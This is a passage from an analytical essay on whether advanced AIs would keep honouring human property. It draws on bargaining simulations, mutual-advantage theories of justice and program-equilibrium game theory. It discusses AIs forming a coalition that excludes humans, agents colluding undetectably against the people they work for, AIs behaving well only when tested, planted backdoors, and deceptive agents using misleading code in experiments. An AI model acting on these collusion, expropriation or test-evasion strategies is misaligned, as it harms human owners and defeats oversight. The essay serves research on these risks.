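| 150 | Equal shares | Conflict | Equal shares |
| 225 | Equal shares | Equal shares | Dark 70, light 30 |
| 260 | Equal shares | Conflict | Dark agents dominate |

The third run produced the kind of discriminatory norm that critics of the precedent argument have in mind. Dark agents treated each other fairly and exploited light ones. Dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, and light agents gave way, because each group expected this of the other. Every agent was doing the best it could given its experience, and chance in early encounters had decided which colour gained the advantage.

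Equal division has an advantage over very long periods. Axtell and colleagues report that a society will be at or near equal shares for everyone most of the time if memories are long enough, the population is large enough relative to memory and random demands are rare enough. But reaching that state may take extremely long. Even with only 10 agents of each colour and a memory of 10, escapes from a class system were so rare that the researchers did not try to measure how long they took. Under similar conditions, a society without tags took about a thousand periods on average to escape general conflict.

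The model understates the danger to humans in some ways. Its two groups are equally strong, but the philosophers LaCroix and O'Connor note that some of the earliest work on this bargaining game showed that power could be pivotal in deciding who gets more. If AIs were much stronger than humans, the outcome would depend less on luck. Light agents also keep 30% only because they could refuse to give way and leave both sides with nothing. Humans who could not block an AI's gains might get much less.

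But the model also leaves out the effect that the precedent argument relies on. Because each agent keeps separate memories for the two colours, nothing that happens between dark and light agents can change what dark agents expect of each other. A dark agent never sees how other dark agents treat light ones. The simulation therefore shows that a discriminating norm can last if AIs judge each other only by how they treat other AIs. It doesn't test whether AIs would judge each other that way, because the model assumes they do.

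The simulated agents also begin with random expectations, whereas AIs would begin with an existing law that covers human owners. In the model, equal sharing is hard to dislodge once agents expect it. This gives some support to Assadi's view that AIs would be "stuck with" the property system they inherited. But the simulated agents can only drift from one norm to another, while AIs could discuss a new rule and adopt it all at once.

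### Rules that protect people who cannot reciprocate

Philosophers have discussed Hume's weak creatures mostly because of what they seem to imply about people with severe disabilities. According to one family of theories, justice is a set of rules that people follow because everyone gains from them. Critics object that such rules would give nothing to people who cannot contribute. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that this objection depends on an extra requirement that only contributors may share in the benefits. He argued that these theories do not need this requirement, and described a society in which self-interested members protect people who can give nothing back. He developed this reply in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

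*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) uses the example of a society whose members meet in pairs over an indefinite number of rounds. In each productive meeting, one member, the provider, produces something valuable and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can refuse the offer and destroy the good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

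The rule is for providers to give half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. A provider becomes guilty by offering an innocent recipient less than half. From then on, other providers give the guilty member nothing, and active recipients reject anything the guilty member offers. A provider who cheats a helpless recipient therefore gains once but loses later, because other members can punish the cheating even though the victim cannot.

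The equivalent for human owners would be a rule that any AI that robs a human loses its own claim to protection. Humans would not need to be able to resist, as long as the other AIs followed the rule. This answers Hume's argument to the extent that weak creatures could have secure property in such a society, because taking it would have consequences.

Sugden shows the same thing in a simpler game, based on the collections British workers took up for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period, one randomly chosen member falls ill and the others decide whether to contribute. Members who fail to make a required contribution lose their good standing, and get no help if they fall ill, until they next contribute as required. Members who are permanently unable to contribute always keep their good standing. Sugden finds that this rule can be self-enforcing if there are not too many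 such members.

Suppose there are 100 members and 10 of them can never contribute. A contribution takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 2 to the recipient, and after each period there is a 95% chance that the scheme continues. A member who refuses to help someone saves 1 unit, but has a 1% chance of being the next to fall ill and would then miss 89 contributions, worth 178 in total. Allowing for the chance that the scheme ends first, the expected loss is about 1.7 units. Members therefore do better by helping, even if the sick person can never return the favour. With these numbers, the rule would still work with up to 46 members who can't contribute. With more than that, there would be too few contributors for the threat of losing their help to deter anyone from refusing.

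However, a rule that excluded the 10 would be just as self-enforcing and would leave the contributors better off. Under the inclusive rule, a contributor contributes 1 in 99% of periods and receives 178 in the other 1%, an average gain of 0.79. Under the exclusive rule, it contributes in only 89% of periods, so its average gain rises to 0.89.

Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf's theory gives contributors good reason to protect people who are temporarily helpless, but not people who are permanently helpless. Contributors may become temporarily helpless themselves, and in one version of Vanderschraaf's model, a member who is inactive more than about 29% of the time gains from a rule of sharing with everyone, even if every recipient that member provides for is inactive. But contributors would do better still by excluding anyone they could identify as permanently helpless. Eriksson adds that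 the right system of punishments can uphold almost any behaviour, so a theory also has to explain why self-interested agents would choose to punish on behalf of people who cannot help them.

Assadi's argument about obsolete AIs has the same problem. A rule could protect the property of obsolete AIs and still exclude humans, who would be easy to identify and would never become productive again.

Humans with property would need less from AIs than the helpless members need from the others in these games. AIs would only have to let them keep what they owned, not give them a share of what AIs produce. AIs would still give up the value of whatever they could have taken. That loss would be small relative to AI wealth if humans owned little, but the games give AIs no reason to accept even a small loss for the sake of people they can safely exclude.

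Sugden agrees that helping permanent dependants is not mutually advantageous, and notes that two self-interested people would never agree to a scheme to which one of them could not contribute. But he thinks the practice of helping dependants could develop out of a mutually advantageous scheme. People tend to apply a rule beyond the cases it was made for, and "everyone who is not sick should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Feelings of humanity could also lead them to the wider rule. Once everyone follows it, self-interest is enough to keep them following it.

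AIs might not share the human feelings in this explanation, but part of it could still apply to them because existing law already protects owners whether or not they are useful. If AIs joined that system, humans would be covered from the beginning, and removing them would take a deliberate change.

Vanderschraaf's example shows that self-interested agents can protect the helpless, though they might not. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, an article in *Synthese*, treats the objection that such protection is contingent as separate from the objection that it is impossible. Vanderschraaf concluded that the theory may be too inclusive instead, since its rules might extend to embryos and some animals. By the same reasoning, a society of farmers could protect hens' eggs by punishing every farmer who took them, but people settled on a different rule, so farmers take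 eggs freely.

### Changing from one rule to the other

AIs could therefore live stably under a law that protects humans or one that excludes them. The dispute is about which law they would end up with, and it matters that they would start with the one that protects humans.

No AI could profitably abandon that rule alone if the others punished thefts from humans, but the AIs could abandon it together. In the example of the sick workers, all 90 contributors would gain from jointly deciding to expel the 10 who can't contribute. Ordinary people might find it hard to organise such a decision, which is part of Hanson's explanation for why workers don't rob retirees. That difficulty would protect humans less from AIs that negotiate quickly and can change the law by agreement.

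The inclusive rule would then survive only if enough of the AIs did not want to change it. A contributor in the example might hesitate if expelling one group made the others wonder who would go next. Expulsion would raise the contributor's average gain from 0.79 to 0.89, so the contributor would do worse on average if expulsion carried more than about an 11% chance of immediately collapsing the whole scheme. Assadi thinks AIs would have good reason to fear something like this. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would have very little reason to, partly because AIs may be able to look into each other's minds to check who intends to keep the agreement.

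## How AIs that read each other's code could cooperate without humans

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which strong AI is widely available and a balance of power between AI systems keeps the law in force. In a brief reply, Yudkowsky said that superintelligent AIs could perform "logical handshakes" with each other, or work together on building systems they all trusted. He argued that this made them a natural coalition without humans, so the balance of power would exist only among the AIs.

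D'Angelo compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share jargon and deal with each other more often than with any one client, so they could collude against the people they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought lawyers wouldn't want to even if they could, because it would leave them worse off and go against their values, and he expected the same of AIs. Yudkowsky agreed about many lawyers, but said that the whole difficulty was building even one AI with such values, and that without one, a coalition of AIs would have no practical reason to protect humans.

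D'Angelo's analogy is stronger if it includes soldiers and police officers, who could overpower everyone else in most countries and usually don't. But they have families outside the force, and they live on taxes from other people's work. AIs would have no human relatives, and humans would no longer do useful work. The analogy still shows that a common language and frequent dealings are not enough to turn a group against outsiders. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on a stronger claim, that AIs could trust each other on grounds that humans cannot share.

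Philosophers and game theorists have studied how agents might cooperate if they could read each other at least partly. Their results don't establish whether real AIs could read each other.

### When it pays to be trustworthy

The philosopher David Gauthier gave an early version of this argument, applied to people, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Salib and Goldstein's game has the same structure before they add trade. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) illustrates the dilemma with armed people in a lawless country, who all keep their weapons although everyone would prefer peace.

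Gauthier asked what kind of person it is best to be in such a situation. An exploiter, whom Gauthier calls a "straightforward maximiser", keeps an agreement only when she gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. A conditional cooperator, whom he calls a "constrained maximiser", cooperates even when she would gain more by cheating, if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. She therefore has to estimate how likely the other person is to cooperate.

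Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, notes that Gauthier's argument assumes that people can change how they make decisions and that they are "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of identifying the other's type. Conditional cooperators then get more offers of cooperation because people can often see that they are trustworthy. AIs that could edit and publish their own code would fit both assumptions better than humans do.

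Gauthier gave a payoff of 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ for no cooperation and 0 for cooperating with an exploiter. The population contains a share r of conditional cooperators, and everyone else is an exploiter. Two probabilities describe how well people read each other:

- p is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise an exploiter, who recognises her and takes advantage.

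A conditional cooperator starts from u′, gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever an exploiter fools her. Her average payoff is u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′. An exploiter averages u′ + rq(1 − u′). It therefore pays to be a conditional cooperator when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

Suppose u′ is one third, u″ is two thirds and half the population cooperates conditionally. The right-hand side is then 3, so cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by an exploiter. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, cooperators get an average payoff of 0.45 and exploiters get 0.40. With the same values of u′ and u″, the threshold falls to about 2.1 when 90% of the population cooperates conditionally and rises to 11 when only 10% does.

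An unreadable partner fails this condition whatever the payoffs. If an AI can't tell trustworthy humans from exploiters, and both are equally good at reading the AI, it is as likely to cooperate with one as with the other, so p equals q and the ratio is 1. The threshold is always above 1, because exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The condition therefore fails even if 99% of humans are trustworthy.

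Being able to read AIs' code would help humans even if AIs could not read humans. An AI could then publish code that cooperates with every human. Trustworthy humans would cooperate in return, and the others would exploit it. With the payoffs above, the AI's average payoff would be two thirds times the share of humans who are trustworthy, compared with one third if it published code that never cooperated and humans responded in kind. Publishing the cooperative code would therefore be better for the AI if more than half of humans were trustworthy. So human owners' inability to read AIs is part of their difficulty, along with AIs' inability to read them.

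Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that even if people can read each other, Gauthier's argument applies only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, not to two rational people who each choose what type to be. The formula partly supports this objection. If both players choose their type and p/q is above 2 in the example, neither of two conditional cooperators would gain by switching to exploitation. But better recognition doesn't make cooperation certain, because two exploiters would also have no reason to switch, since a lone cooperator facing an exploiter can only lose.

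Much of this problem would disappear if nobody ever mistook an exploiter for a cooperator. Then q would be zero, and a conditional cooperator would lose nothing to exploiters and gain from every other cooperator she recognised. Conditional cooperation would be worthwhile even if very few others practised it. Computer programs might be able to recognise each other this reliably, though people can't.

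### Programs that read programs

Ordinary game theory assumes that when one player changes strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption and find that players who may see each other's strategies can reach better outcomes. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had already studied the case where players see each other's strategies in full. In his setup, two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

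Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though they play the game only once.

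The method works only between exact copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that the program would defect against a version of itself with a harmless comment added. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to all-out war between incompatible cliques. AIs that cooperated only with exact copies would shut out most other AIs along with humans, so they would not form the coalition that Yudkowsky described.

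Barasz and colleagues studied programs that respond to what another program will do, however its code is written. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Which one occurs follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

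Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. This does not let the system prove every statement, because it can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove from the two programs' code that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

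The two FairBots cooperate even if they share no text. Their makers can write them in different programming languages, and in many cases the two can even use different proof systems. This is much closer to a coalition of AIs with different designs.

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch showed that two copies of a version that searches only up to a fixed length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. It also describes programs that simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. Each program sometimes acts without running a simulation, so that they don't simulate each other forever. If that happens 5% of the time, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average.

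Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked cooperation between such programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also studied CupodBot, which reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it can prove that the other program will defect. CupodBot cooperates with the length-limited version of FairBot, which defects against it. Swapping the two actions throughout the FairBot proof also shows that two CupodBots defect against each other if their search limit is high enough.

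### Two ways to be left out

Barasz and colleagues considered it a fault that FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so they designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets the highest payoff.

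The table shows the results using Gauthier's example payoffs multiplied by three, with the row program's payoff first. An opaque player is one whose choice the programs can't prove anything about. The opaque player's column gives the payoffs first if it defects, then if it cooperates.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Unconditional cooperator | Opaque player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 or 3, 0 |
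| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 or 3, 0 |

Both programs defect against the opaque player because neither can find the proof it needs. An opaque player who intended to cooperate would still get 0, because it has no way to show its intention. One who expected the programs to defect would defect too and get 1.

FairBot and PrudentBot differ only in how they treat the unconditional cooperator, but this difference matters for human owners. Human intentions are hard to read. But if humans were too weak to harm an AI, it could safely predict that they would leave its property alone without knowing what they intended. Such humans would be more like the unconditional cooperator than the opaque player, so an AI built like FairBot would leave their property alone, while one built like PrudentBot would take it.

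Once humans are too weak to be dangerous, AIs' inability to verify them can no longer explain their exclusion. The explanation must then be that humans can't retaliate, which was Hume's reason for saying that justice would not apply to his imaginary weak creatures. Making humans easier to read would not solve this problem, since PrudentBot reads the code of a program that always cooperates and still exploits it.

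Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Barasz and colleagues add that if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and choose its mutations accordingly, people might well negotiate with it.

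Humans are closer to the negotiating virus, since they can anticipate a robbery and threaten to respond. The threat helps them only if the response would harm the AI. A human who promised to fight back but could do no damage would technically pass PrudentBot's second test, because he would defect against an unconditional defector. But the AI would lose nothing when he defected, so the two would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would have no reason to use a program that spared him for making that promise.

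An AI might also have only partial knowledge of another's code. Duclaux and colleagues describe programs that receive only a list of possible partners and the probability of each. One version tests every possible partner and cooperates if those that would provably cooperate have a high enough combined probability. With a threshold of 60%, it would cooperate if that probability were 70%. Unlike FairBot, it can be exploited if its actual partner is not one of them.

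In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable and led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time. But if both players can always change what they will do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes in which neither randomises are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Secretly deciding to break a promise is one such change. A partial view of another agent is therefore useful only if it reveals something about what that agent will choose.

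### Transparency allows many different rules

Tennenholtz showed that the method works in any game, not only the prisoner's dilemma. Players can submit programs that carry out an agreed plan and punish anyone whose program departs from it. The plan is stable as long as each player gets at least its floor, which is the amount it could secure even if all the others tried to make its payoff as low as possible.

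Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a more general version for two players. Folk theorems show that almost any outcome can be stable when players can respond to each other's conduct, and they normally require players to meet repeatedly. In this version, one meeting is enough because each player binds itself to a rule that depends on the rule the other has chosen. Commitment is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without it.

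In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Because the lawyers know each other's type, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible ones and avoid a costly fight. D'Angelo's lawyers could have used their familiarity with each other against their clients, but here the clients benefit from it because the lawyers still work for them.

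Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers prizes that players can't divide. In another of their games, a prize is worth 10 to a player who fights for it while the other gives way, but each gets only 2 if both fight. Whatever the other does, each player does better by fighting. With binding commitments, they can hold a lottery that neither can rig. For example, each secretly submits 1 or 2, and one player gets the prize if the numbers match while the other gets it if they differ. A player who chooses at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other submits, and both average 5. Two AIs could use such a lottery to decide which of them takes a human-owned power station. They could also use it to settle disputes over property that belongs to neither of them, and leave the human's property alone.

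The theorem does little to predict which of these the AIs would do. Kalai and colleagues extend it to more than two players if those who punish can coordinate. Suppose three AIs own 10 units each and humans own 3 units in total. Each AI's floor is the 2 units it can keep if the other two attack it, and the humans' floor is zero because they can keep nothing if the AIs attack them.

| | Each AI | Humans |
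|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps what they own | 10 | 3 |
| AIs divide human property equally | 11 | 0 |
| Floor | 2 | 0 |

Neither rule leaves anyone below their floor, so programs could enforce either. To protect humans, each AI could submit a program that leaves everyone's property alone if the other AIs have submitted the same program, and otherwise helps attack any that haven't. An AI that switched to a program that robs humans would end up with 2 instead of 10. Under the other rule, the AIs would submit programs that seize human property and punish any AI that takes more than its share. This arrangement is just as stable and gives each AI 1 unit more.

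The table also shows that the theorem guarantees each AI only the 2 units it could defend alone, and guarantees humans nothing. The theorem allows equilibria in which humans are protected as well as ones in which the AIs take everything.

Program equilibrium deals with one difficulty for schemes that protect the helpless, such as Vanderschraaf's. Members of such a scheme may not want to punish someone who has cheated a person they don't need, but an AI whose program already commits it to punishing will do so anyway. But the same difficulty arises earlier, when each AI decides whether to submit such a program. Like the scheme for sick workers, the equilibrium also doesn't stop all the AIs from switching together, which would gain each of them 1 unit. Koons raises a similar problem for Gauthier, arguing that coalitions among part of a population cast doubt on whether it is rational to be just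 to everyone.

Kalai and colleagues say that so many equilibria make a high degree of coordination necessary. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would be unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but would probably succeed if they could talk, even if nothing they said was binding. AIs could presumably talk too, but the theorem gives them no reason to choose the existing law over a rule for AIs alone.

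### Refusing to deal with AIs that rob humans

Instead of attacking an AI that robs humans, other AIs might prefer the milder response of refusing to do business with it. Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code, including how they treat a third party. They doubt that programs that do this arbitrarily would arise naturally, but their framework can be used to work out what such a rule would do.

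A guard program could cooperate only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate both with it and with a program that always cooperates. This guard cooperates with FairBot, which passes both tests, but not with PrudentBot, which defects against programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot then can't prove that the guard will cooperate, so it defects too, and each gets a payoff of 1.

PrudentBot therefore scores 1 more than FairBot against an unconditional cooperator and 1 less against a guard. If AIs met guards more often than defenceless parties, they would score higher by sparing the defenceless. Humans wouldn't need to retaliate or be readable to AIs, as long as AIs could read how other AIs treated humans.

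However, a guard gets only 1 when it meets PrudentBot, while FairBot gets 2 because it and PrudentBot cooperate. An AI could therefore avoid robbing humans but keep trading with AIs that robbed them, and leave others to punish the robbers. If successful programs spread, FairBots would become more common relative to guards wherever there were PrudentBots, and there might soon be too few guards to discourage robbery.

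Koons examined this problem in Gauthier's theory, where the misconduct is demanding an unfairly large share. In a game with four people, two choose whether to refuse unfair partners or deal with anyone who offers some benefit. The table gives their payoffs under two versions of refusal. In the second, anyone who refuses unfair partners also refuses people who deal with unfair partners.

| | Refusing only unfair partners | Also refusing those who deal with them |
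|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| One refuses, the other deals | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Both deal | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the first version, each person does better by dealing with an unfair partner, whatever the other does, so neither keeps refusing. In the second, anyone who deals with an unfair partner loses the other person's cooperation, so it is stable for both to refuse, but also for both to deal. Koons applies the rule without limit, so that people also refuse to deal with those who deal with those who deal with unfair partners, and so on.

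Humans would find such a rule very hard to apply, because they would have to know the business principles of everyone in a long chain. AIs that could read each other's code might be able to check those principles. Mutual transparency, the basis of the coalition against humans in the objection, could therefore also support an unusually thorough boycott on humans' behalf.

But the two people in Koons's game refuse unfair partners to get better terms for themselves. AIs that boycotted anyone who robbed humans would mainly be protecting humans. They would have a selfish reason to do it only if robbing humans made their own property less safe, as the precedent argument claims. Reading each other's code would help AIs enforce such a boycott without giving them a reason to want it.

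Humans might not know which rule the AIs had adopted. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. For example, two AIs could each run code that respected human property until both had verified that the other was ready to take it. Until then, a human who could see only their behaviour could not tell them apart from AIs that meant to respect it permanently.

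### Enforcers that several AIs build together

AIs might be able to make binding agreements without reading each other's minds. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or that two AIs could oversee the building of a third AI that both trust to represent their interests. This would take a lot of effort, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefits of reliable agreements could be enormous.

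The second method lets two AIs cooperate without either showing its own code to a possible enemy. They agree on a design for the new AI, check that it will do what they want, and watch its construction to make sure that nobody substitutes something else. They then give it enough control over their assets or weapons to punish whichever of them breaks the agreement. Each has to trust only the new AI, which it has checked, and not the other AI. The arrangement resembles Tennenholtz's game, in which the players give their programs to a computer and don't have to be readable themselves.

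An enforcer of this kind could weaken the precedent argument. Suppose its design protects every AI's property but lets the AIs divide what humans own. An AI that had checked the design would have less reason to fear being robbed after humans were, because the enforcer would stop the other AIs from going further. But to reassure it fully, the enforcer would have to be strong enough to resist all the AIs that might later want to change the rule. The enforcer would then be stronger than the rest combined, which would end the balance of power the argument depends on. A weaker enforcer would preserve that balance, but the AIs would still have some fear of being robbed next.

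AIs could also build an enforcer that protected human owners, and existing law would provide a list of who owned what. But humans would have trouble making sure they were included. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are unlikely to be skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design for a mind, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. They say there may be a level of skill above which minds can reliably spot swindlers, but think humans are extremely unlikely to have reached it.

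In Gauthier's terms, this reverses the roles. A human who is equally likely to accept an honest design and a dishonest one has a p/q ratio of 1, so would do better to rely on neither. But refusing would not protect the human's property if the AIs could build the enforcer without human consent.

Humans might try to get round this by handing their side of an agreement to an AI whose code the other AIs could inspect. Tennenholtz's game has a similar arrangement, since the players are people and only their programs have to be readable. The human owners' commitments would then be as easy to check as anyone else's, provided the AI representing them controlled what the owners did. But the owners would also need to know that the AI was working for them, and they couldn't learn that by reading a design they didn't understand. They would need an AI they already had good reason to trust, and Yudkowsky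 had told D'Angelo that building even one such AI was the hard part.

A loyal representative would also need something to bargain with. In the example with three AIs, humans' floor would be zero whatever rule it committed them to. It would be in a much better position if it negotiated while AIs still needed human workers, or while humans could still refuse to give AIs control of power stations and weapons. It could then ask for protection in return for human cooperation, and for an enforcer that would uphold the agreement after humans had nothing left to offer.

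## Can AIs verify each other, and can humans be verified?

Yudkowsky's coalition depends on AIs being able to check each other's intentions while humans have no comparable way to prove theirs. Assadi doubts both points. In the essay he published as guive, he writes that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and are more like brains than like formally verifiable software. A network's behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules that result, so a reader can't learn what a network will do just by reading its weights, as they could with FairBot's code.

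Assadi accepts that AIs might gain something by sharing their weights, but he isn't sure this would give them an advantage over humans, since scanners can examine human brains too. He has similar doubts about AIs that several parties build to enforce an agreement. One party could plant a back door, a hidden flaw that it knows how to exploit, and less sophisticated parties, whether humans or weaker AIs, might be unable to find it. They would then have to trust the enforcer.

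Filan argued the opposite in the AXRP interview. An AI's developers can record all the data it trained on, along with settings such as the learning rate. They can also inspect every artificial neuron in its network. Filan wished that researchers could learn more from these inspections, but Assadi agreed that they were ahead of human neuroscience. Filan expected the training records to help most with coordination, because AIs that knew each other's histories could more easily tell how alike they were.

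Both could be right, because AIs might be much easier to inspect than humans but still too hard to inspect for one AI to risk its property on the result.

### Reading another agent's program

Language models are good at reading short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested them on 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct on 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and on 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

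Gauthier's formula shows roughly how useful this accuracy would be. Suppose AIs could tell conditional cooperators from exploiters 88% of the time, with independent errors. Two cooperators would recognise each other in 77% of meetings, and an exploiter would fool a cooperator in about 11%, so p/q would be about 7. With the payoffs from the earlier example, conditional cooperation would be the better strategy if more than about 16% of AIs practised it. If half of them did, 75% accuracy would be enough. However, the programs in the test came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise them.

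Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

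Open code did not guarantee cooperation. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they frequently used feints (code written mainly to mislead the opponent), but they did not score much better than their opponents. The study reports payoffs, not how often agents cooperated. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the purely selfish agents took over in the Coin Game, while both cooperative and deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma.

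The programs also read the opponent's code most in the first match and then relied more on the history of play, although the agents kept adapting to each other. So even when they could read the full code, these agents often found past behaviour a good enough guide, and humans can provide a record of that too.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes language models that read another agent's code as "approximate interpreters". Unlike FairBot's proofs, their readings can be wrong. But o4-mini and Kimi K2 date from 2025, and newer models are much better at working with code, so difficulty reading short programs is unlikely to prevent AIs from trusting each other.

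### The program and the model that wrote it

In these games, the researchers ran whatever program an agent submitted, so anyone who understood the program knew how the agent would play, without having to understand the language model that wrote it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents may know less about each other outside a controlled experiment. There, an AI could show one program and run another, or replace the program the next day.

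Hardware could prevent some of this cheating. A chip can sign a statement about which program it is running, using a secret key that the program can't read. An AI could also send a distant computer a puzzle that takes 10 seconds on a genuine chip and at least 20 on any known imitation, and then time the answer. This test would fail if the other side had secretly built faster chips. Even when such checks work, they show only which program is running. If that program is a large neural network, its behaviour is still hard to predict.

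AIs could avoid this difficulty by giving a short program sole control of an asset. For example, a program could hold a payment and release it when the goods arrive, so neither party would need to understand the other's mind. A program would have more trouble enforcing a rule against expropriation because an AI could break the rule in many ways. It could vote for a law that cancels human shares, lend money to a thief or ignore a robbery. Others can rely on an AI to respect property in general only if they can predict what the AI itself will do.

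They could test it, but an AI might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters opportunism only if an agent can't tell tests from real situations. An AI offered a chance to steal a power station might well suspect a test, and would have good reason to behave until it was sure the chance was real.

Sharing weights would in principle allow a more direct check. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the readable programs of the classical theory with lists of numerical parameters. In its model, even players who learn selfishly move towards cooperation if each player's behaviour responds strongly enough to the other's parameters. But the model specifies how parameters turn into actions, and working that out is the main difficulty with a large neural network.

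### Trusting an AI because it is similar

AIs might instead trust each other because they are alike, as Filan suggested. If two AIs use the same underlying model, each can guess what the other will do from what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at the highest scores.

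The models were bad at judging whether a score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as meaningless. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to each other. When the researchers based the similarity score on how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the models nearly always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When each model instead judged the similarity after reading its partner's answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

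AIs might therefore start cooperating on the basis of a label before they can verify anything. That would worry human owners, who could not claim the same resemblance. But this trust would be easy to abuse, because an exploiter would only need a high score. An AI with a lot to lose would want better evidence than these models accepted.

### What researchers could see inside AIs in late 2026

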